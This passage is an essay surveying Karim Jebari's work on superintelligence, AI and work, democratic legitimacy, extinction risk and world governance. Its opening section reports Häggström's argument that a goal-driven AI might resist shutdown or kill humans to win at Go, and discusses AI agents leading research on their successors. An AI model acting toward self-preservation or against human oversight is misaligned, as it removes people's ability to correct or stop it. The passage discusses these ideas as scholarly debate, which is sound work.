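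Olle Häggström, Jebari's colleague on the AI Futures blog, has a much darker view of what a machine with a simple goal might do. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, also uses a board game as his example. He thinks a superintelligent AI whose goal was to win at Go could well conclude that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. He was answering Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who had argued that a machine that intelligent would also be able to reflect on its goals and see that the plan was wrong.

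Häggström relies on two theses from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Häggström argues that reflection would rarely change a machine's final goal, because a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would judge any new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce.

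He allows exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI could threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the machine switched to preserving ecosystems, and offer the machine 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agreed. The machine would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue more generally that an AI might have reason to alter its own goals to cooperate or bargain better. These cases show that a machine can reason its way from one final goal to a quite different one, but they don't refute Jebari and Lundborg, since a machine that wants paperclips already has a productive desire.

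Both sides can be right about board games, because each assumes a different goal for the machine. A machine that wanted to win as many games of Go as possible would have a productive desire and a reason to interfere with people, whereas wanting to arrange stones on a digital board is not a productive desire. The practical question is which kind of goal developers actually give a machine when they train it to play, and answering it takes more than careful definitions.

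In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), Häggström himself calls the theory tentative and thanks Jebari for advice. The article appeared directly before the paper on techne in the same journal issue. Häggström still thinks the danger is considerable, and in 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10 per cent.

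### The general-purpose agents of 2026

Since 2020, companies have deliberately built general-purpose agents that write software, use tools and work for long periods without help. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, cites a finding by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. That was near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks.

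Such agents do not contradict the central claim of the AlphaZero paper, because their developers trained them for general use. They are therefore no evidence that a narrow program can make itself general. But limiting the creation of general agents now seems less realistic than Jebari and Lundborg hoped at the end of the preprint, since several companies compete to sell them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) also bears on how fast machines are catching up with people. The company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Such a rapid rise is hard to reconcile with a prolonged transition, at least for this kind of work.

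The share of work that Claude leads differs from the gain in speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would take 74 per cent of the original time and go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Doubling the speed would require a share of 50 per cent. This calculation leaves out any help Claude gives with work that people still lead. The result is consistent with Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in the report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast.

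Outsiders have had only limited success in checking this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and much of it was open to several interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a better fit for Jebari and Lundborg's view that organisations can control AI than for their view that the transition will be slow.

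Jebari and Lundborg imagined the outside influence as a human programmer who decides which desires a machine will have. When Claude leads part of the research behind the next model, some of that influence comes from an AI system instead. Their argument allows for this, because Claude is already a general agent and the next model is a separate system. But humans then have less direct control over a new system's desires than Jebari and Lundborg assumed.

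### Work and public authority

According to his profile at the Institute for Futures Studies, Jebari still studies the assumptions behind talk of superintelligence in the project led by Eva Erman. His other work on AI concerns systems that employers and authorities already use.

In their 2023 paper on the future of work, Jebari and Markus Furendal start from the common contrast between AI that replaces workers and AI that enables them to produce more. They argue that the enabling scenario, which many people prefer because it avoids mass unemployment, covers two very different outcomes. This scenario assumes that people and machines work together, according to the abstract on PhilPeople. With augmentation, workers produce more and also have better opportunities to develop skills, belong to a community and contribute to society. With stunting, they produce more while these opportunities shrink.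 Their example is Amazon's warehouses. When software tells a worker which shelf to walk to and what to pick up, the warehouse may ship more parcels while the worker learns less and rarely speaks to anyone.

One reply is that people can develop skills and find company outside work. A dull job with good pay and a 25-hour week might leave someone better off than an interesting one that takes 40 hours. This is reasonable where employees share in the gains from higher productivity, but a warehouse worker who gets neither more pay nor shorter hours has nothing to make up for the loss.

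Jebari wrote his paper on democratic legitimacy with the political scientists Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg. They argue that an authority can't justify using machine learning merely by showing that it makes decisions more efficient and accurate. On the theory they use, an official decision is democratically legitimate only if it serves the aims of the elected lawmakers, rests on reasons that fit those aims, and is open to the public. Machine learning relies on statistical patterns that may be too complex for anyone to follow. If an agency refuses a benefit because an applicant's data resemble those of people who committed fraud, it can show the applicant a score, but that score is not a legal reason for the refusal.

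Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari do not reject every use of machine learning. Their view of a system depends largely on whether it replaces decisions that people used to make for accessible reasons, and on whether the surrounding institutions still guarantee citizens such reasons.

Human officials can be opaque too. A caseworker may refuse an application on a hunch and find a respectable reason afterwards. But the caseworker has to put that reason in writing, and a court can test it against the law. An authority could demand the same from a caseworker who uses a machine's prediction, though this would achieve little if the caseworker had four minutes per case and almost always followed the prediction.

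## The Mimir Center, the long-term future and Swedish public debate

In his 2014 article on refuges, Jebari asked how some people might survive a catastrophe. At the Mimir Center, a project that the Institute for Futures Studies ran from 2023 to 2025, he examined whether such catastrophes will always be as likely as they are now.

### A project on the long-term future

The centre had six subjects, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research*: the long-term management of outer space; the climate crisis, planetary boundaries and systemic vulnerabilities; stagnation, social collapse and lasting disorder; relations between humans and animals; decisions and planning under great uncertainty; and personal identity and emulated minds (human minds copied onto computers). The subject of decisions and planning under great uncertainty is close to the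 problem of Jebari's doctoral thesis. The centre's money came through Effective Giving, which advises philanthropists.

Seven of the nine people on the project were philosophers: Jebari, Joe Roussos, Gustaf Arrhenius, Andrea Asker, Tim Campbell, Julia Mosquera and H. Orri Stefánsson. The other two were Emma Engström and the computer scientist Anders Sandberg.

Ingdahl (2024) calls Jebari the centre's initiator. The institute now lists Roussos as principal investigator and Jebari as the previous one. Jebari writes in his profile that he "recently" led the centre. Neither source gives a date or reason for the change. Jebari stayed on as a member.

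### Why the value of prevention depends on later risk

*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper for the centre by Jebari and Julia Adler (2025), defends the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that extinction risk is unusually high now and will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Few people dispute that the risk is unusually high now. Jebari and Adler argue for the later permanent fall, which many writers on extinction have assumed without much argument.

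They start from an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the probability of extinction or irreversible social collapse this century at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity's chance of getting through ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 per cent, so preventing extinction this century would probably only postpone it. Ord's figure includes collapse, which makes it somewhat too high for extinction alone, but this conclusion would be similar at one in ten. If the risk instead fell close to zero, preventing extinction this century could make an enormous future possible. Nick Bostrom has suggested that our supercluster of galaxies could hold 10²³ people.

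Thorstad (2022), a critic, gives the most careful treatment of this point in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. He assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v at a risk of 20 per cent and 999v at 0.1 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 0.1v whatever the initial risk, because a higher risk makes the cut larger but the future less valuable in the same proportion. At 20 per cent, the cut removes two percentage points of risk from a future worth 5v to those who survive the century. At 2 per cent, it removes only 0.2 points, but from a future worth 50v.

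The time of perils hypothesis breaks this balance, because the risk is high now and the future after it is long. Thorstad calculates what cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth if the risk were 20 per cent per century during the perilous period and much lower afterwards. The unit is the value of one century:

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
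|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

The values are large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny, so anyone who uses the hypothesis to argue that preventing extinction has astronomical value has to explain why both would be true. Thorstad considers three explanations and finds none convincing: that humanity will grow wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that people will settle other planets. Jebari and Adler offer a fourth explanation.

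### How world governance would lower the risk

Their explanation is a world system of governance, a set of global institutions that would make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. It could be a world state with a monopoly on force or a looser union of states, and Jebari and Adler don't commit to either.

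The system would reduce the risk of war between great powers. They argue that only these wars are likely to involve enough nuclear weapons to threaten the whole human species. Even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with their present arsenals, would probably not cause a nuclear winter severe enough to do so.

Rivalry between governments is dangerous even without war, because governments that fear one another develop weapons quickly and often carelessly. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. Jebari and Adler expect similar pressure in a race to build advanced AI.

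Global institutions would also help with dangers that no enemy causes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, countries hoarded tests and protective equipment. On climate change, each country is tempted to leave the cost to others, and a world authority could tax or sanction those that did. Some defences also require trust. Carl Sagan warned that a system for deflecting asteroids would increase extinction risk in a world without such institutions, because whoever can push an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to push one towards it. States spent $2.4 trillion on their armed forces in 2023. A more peaceful world could use some of that money against other risks, though Jebari and Adler admit there is no guarantee that it would.

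This makes it plausible that a world system of governance would help, but it is harder to say by how much. Thorstad had briefly considered international unity and found it too weak. A large country already has about a twentieth of the world's population to protect, so a government responsible for everyone would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. If the risk fell in proportion, it would drop from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, the figure in the least favourable column of the table.

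Jebari and Adler reply that Thorstad is looking at the wrong mechanism. They argue that unity would reduce the risk mainly by removing the conditions that lead states to arm against one another, which wouldn't require governments to care more about extinction. This is a good reply, since two leaders who both dread nuclear war can still end up in one. But it removes Thorstad's upper limit without giving another figure, and Jebari and Adler say the size of the reduction is difficult to predict.

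If the new system cut the risk from one in six per century to one in sixty, humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 years would rise from about 16 to about 85 per cent. Its chance of surviving 10,000 years would still be only about 19 per cent. To bring the risk down to 0.01 per cent per century, the system would have to divide the original risk by more than 1,600.

Jebari and Adler seem to accept something like this. They conclude that their argument strengthens the case for surviving the coming centuries, and perhaps millennia, but may not do so for a billion years. This conclusion is reasonable, but much weaker than the hypothesis they set out to defend. The Institute for Futures Studies was less cautious in its annual report for 2024, writing that the centre had shown how a global system of governance could "radically" reduce existential risks.

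Some dangers would also remain even with peace between states. Thorstad points out that pessimists about extinction worry most about misaligned AI and bioterrorism. Jebari and Adler think terrorists are unlikely to cause destruction on the scale of an extinction. This is persuasive for a bomb, but less so for an engineered virus that spreads by itself.

World governance could weaken a protection that Jebari valued in 2014, when he treated human diversity as a safety factor and wanted safety barriers to be independent of one another. Separate states are a little like separate barriers, because if one adopts a disastrous technology, another may refuse it. If a single world regulator made the same mistake, it would affect everyone. The regulator could also become a tyranny with no outside power left to oppose it. A permanent tyranny would count as an existential risk, but Jebari and Adler discuss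 only extinction. A system in which several authorities had to agree before acting would be safer in both respects.

### Whether the world is heading there

Specialists in international relations call the present system anarchic, meaning that no authority above the states can force them to obey. Jebari and Adler argue that writers from three rival schools expect this anarchy to end.

Realists think states act mainly to survive. After 1945 some concluded that nuclear weapons had made it impossible for states to secure their survival on their own. James Burnham argued in 1947 that the result would be either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire that alone controlled the weapons. Daniel Deudney prefers an arrangement without a world state, in which several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use weapons of mass destruction.

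For constructivists, ideas such as honour and recognition shape what states do. Alexander Wendt argues that a world state is inevitable, and guesses that it will take about 200 years. People and nations want others to recognise them as equals, and will sometimes risk their safety for it. A master can't get this from a slave, because recognition from someone he despises is worth little, and the slave will rebel, so only mutual recognition is stable. As states come to recognise one another, they fight more limited wars and join forces against the few that still threaten the rest. But any state can leave such an arrangement. Recognition becomes a right only if someone can enforce it, and in Wendt's view only a world state could.

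Liberals trust in trade, institutions and democracy. Trade makes war more expensive and creates a need for courts and common rules. Institutions take a lot of effort to set up but little to maintain, so states tend to stay in them. Democracies rarely fight each other, and Francis Fukuyama expects democracy to spread because it satisfies human needs better than other systems do. The result would resemble a worldwide European Union.

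The argument's real strength is that if rival theories of why states act all led to the same prediction, it would matter less which of them was right. But the prediction would have to follow from each theory, and it does not follow from realism as a whole. Burnham offered two outcomes, and almost eighty years later neither has happened. Deudney mostly explains which arrangement would keep states safe, and states may fail to adopt it.

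John Mearsheimer, one of the best-known living realists, denies that a world system can emerge. He argues that states without a protector must compete for power, and that powerful states use institutions as tools. He also argues that no state can conquer the world, because it is too hard to send armies across oceans. Jebari and Adler answer the second point by listing nuclear-powered fleets, drones, space-based equipment and cyber warfare, which let states project force much further than the British Empire could. They leave the first point aside because liberals dispute it, though it is the more serious of the two. If the new technology allowed one state to dominate the rest, that state would probably have to win the kind of war that world governance is supposed to prevent.

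Jebari and Adler base their estimate of timing on the past fifty years. World trade grew from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022, and states set up bodies such as the International Criminal Court. Extrapolating from this, they expect a world system within a few centuries, if it comes at all. But nearly all the growth in trade's share came before the financial crisis of 2008, and the European powers traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914. In the institute's annual report for 2024, its director, Arrhenius, described Europe in the spring of 2025 as in its worst security crisis since the Second World War. Neither fifty years of growing cooperation nor a few bad years can establish or refute a forecast about centuries.

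The delay matters because the risk accumulates. If the risk is one in six per century, humanity would have a 69 per cent chance of lasting the 200 years that Wendt guesses, but only a 40 per cent chance of lasting 500.

The system would also have to last, and no state or empire has come close to the permanence that the hypothesis requires. Here Jebari and Adler rely on the theorists, who each expect their own version to be stable. Deudney adds that Earth must remain the only geopolitical actor, a condition that a large settlement on Mars might break. If world governance had a one-in-ten chance of breaking down each century, it would last about a thousand years on average, and then the old dangers could return.

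### The hinge of history, other civilisations and the biosphere

People who believe in a time of perils often also believe that those alive today have unusual power over everything that comes later. Derek Parfit called such a moment the "hinge of history". In *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?* (2025), Jebari and his co-authors Roussos, Adler, Campbell, Engström and Sandberg doubt that the phrase is of much use.

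They assess six definitions from philosophers, futurists and activists, and add a new one based on decision theory. A good definition should centre on human agency, make a difference to decisions, and affect how people use their resources. None of the seven fully meets all three criteria, which are hard to combine. For example, if an asteroid were certain to hit Earth next year and nobody could stop it, the year would be decisive for the future, but no human choice would matter. William MacAskill avoids this problem by asking when someone who cares about the long term would most want an extra unit of resources to be spent. But Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds important ambiguities in that definition.

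Roussos and colleagues conclude that strong action against present risks doesn't require the present to be the most critical moment in history, and that it is better to look at particular risks and decisions. This is compatible with the paper on world governance, which two of the same people worked on. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, without counting anyone in the future. Only the much larger claim that prevention has astronomical value needs the time of perils hypothesis.

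Jebari had written about distant futures before the centre opened. In "Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension" (2022), he and Sandberg addressed ecocentrists, who hold that ecosystems matter for their own sake. A few of them would welcome the irreversible collapse of industrial civilisation. Jebari and Sandberg point out that the brightening Sun will eventually destroy the biosphere, and that only a technological civilisation could postpone this. Ecocentrists therefore have a reason to want our civilisation to survive. That reason is weaker if the collapse would not be permanent, because someone would have hundreds of millions of years to build another.

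In a 2024 article in *The Monist*, Jebari and Asker discuss whether humanity should try to contact extraterrestrial civilisations. In an earlier game-theoretical model, contact leads to a Hobbesian trap, in which two civilisations attack because each fears that the other will strike first. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Jebari and Asker argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist unobserved. An attacker would then have to worry about witnesses. In this argument, peace depends on the number of civilisations, with no government above them, whereas Jebari expects lasting safety on Earth to come from institutions. The difference is defensible, since civilisations light years apart could hardly run a court together, but fear of witnesses may also persuade everyone to hide.

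### Talks, interviews and unfinished projects

Jebari's public appearances in the first years were mostly about AI. In an interview after a seminar on AI in health care on 31 August 2017, he said that human physical abilities would continue to lose importance as more tasks were automated (Stockholm Science City, *Human capabilities increasingly important in our digital society*, 2017). Much of the work that machines have taken over since then is mental, such as programming. That year he also commented on a draft by Anders Ekholm, then the institute's deputy director, who thanks him in an essay on how humans and machines should divide work (Ekholm, 2017). The association of Swedish municipalities and county councils paid for the essay.

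In several of the talks, Jebari warned against exaggeration. On 16 May 2019 he gave a lecture on myths about AI and its uses for researchers in the humanities, which Umeå University announced in *Humlab Talk AI* (2019). In a filmed workshop talk, *The social impact of AI*, Jebari (2020) advised researchers on choosing questions and avoiding hype. He also opened a seminar series at Chalmers with his argument about superintelligent agents, according to the Chalmers AI Research Centre's *AI Ethics*.

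By 2024 Jebari was discussing a wider range of subjects. In June the Mimir Center sent a delegation to a workshop on ethics and technology in Hong Kong. Waldemar Ingdahl afterwards interviewed him about AI ethics, animal ethics, "unknown unknowns", panspermia (the spread of life between planets) and the effect of climate change on democracy in the Sahel. The interview was a less independent test of his views than a newspaper interview would have been, because Ingdahl is a research communicator at the same institute (Institute for Futures Studies, *Waldemar Ingdahl*).

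On 24 September 2024 Jebari took part in the launch of a Swedish anthology on AI and power over decisions, edited by Maja Fjaestad and Simon Vinge. The seminar was about algorithms that help decide school places, care and benefits, and whether citizens can challenge them. His paper on democratic legitimacy deals with a similar subject. The other participants included Vinge, chief economist at a trade union, and Furendal, who moderated.

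Ten days later he appeared on a panel in Uppsala with the philosopher Timothy Morton, the innovation adviser Michela Magas and the game designer Doris Rusch. The organisers wanted an answer to what Uppsala University's *Possible Worlds* (2024) calls "future fatigue", caused by a daily stream of dystopian images. Audience members used AI to make pictures of possible futures, and the panel responded to them. Jebari also argued in a Danish podcast interview, FARSIGHT's *Futurism Has Become Reactionary w/ Karim Jebari*, that futurism had become backward-looking.

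The organisers recorded who spoke and on what subject, but seldom who disagreed with Jebari. It is also unclear how much he has written for the press. The Institute for Futures Studies counted eight opinion articles by its researchers in national newspapers in 2024, but didn't list them by author. In his profile at the institute, Jebari says he often appears in the media and has co-written several reports, inquiries and government assignments. The profile is the only source for the co-written work, and in it he doesn't name the authorities that gave him the assignments or say what he recommended.

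Two more projects are known mainly from the profile. One is Jebari's popular science book about how the climate crisis interacts with security policy, a subject that fits his view that rivalry between states makes shared dangers worse. The other is an educational board game, developed within the Mimir Center, to teach policymakers about important research findings. About a hundred theatre workers played a board game in another of the institute's projects, on artistic leadership. In the spirit of Jebari's convergence seminars, a game could let a minister try out a policy and see it fail, but the designers would have to decide in advance how likely each failure was.
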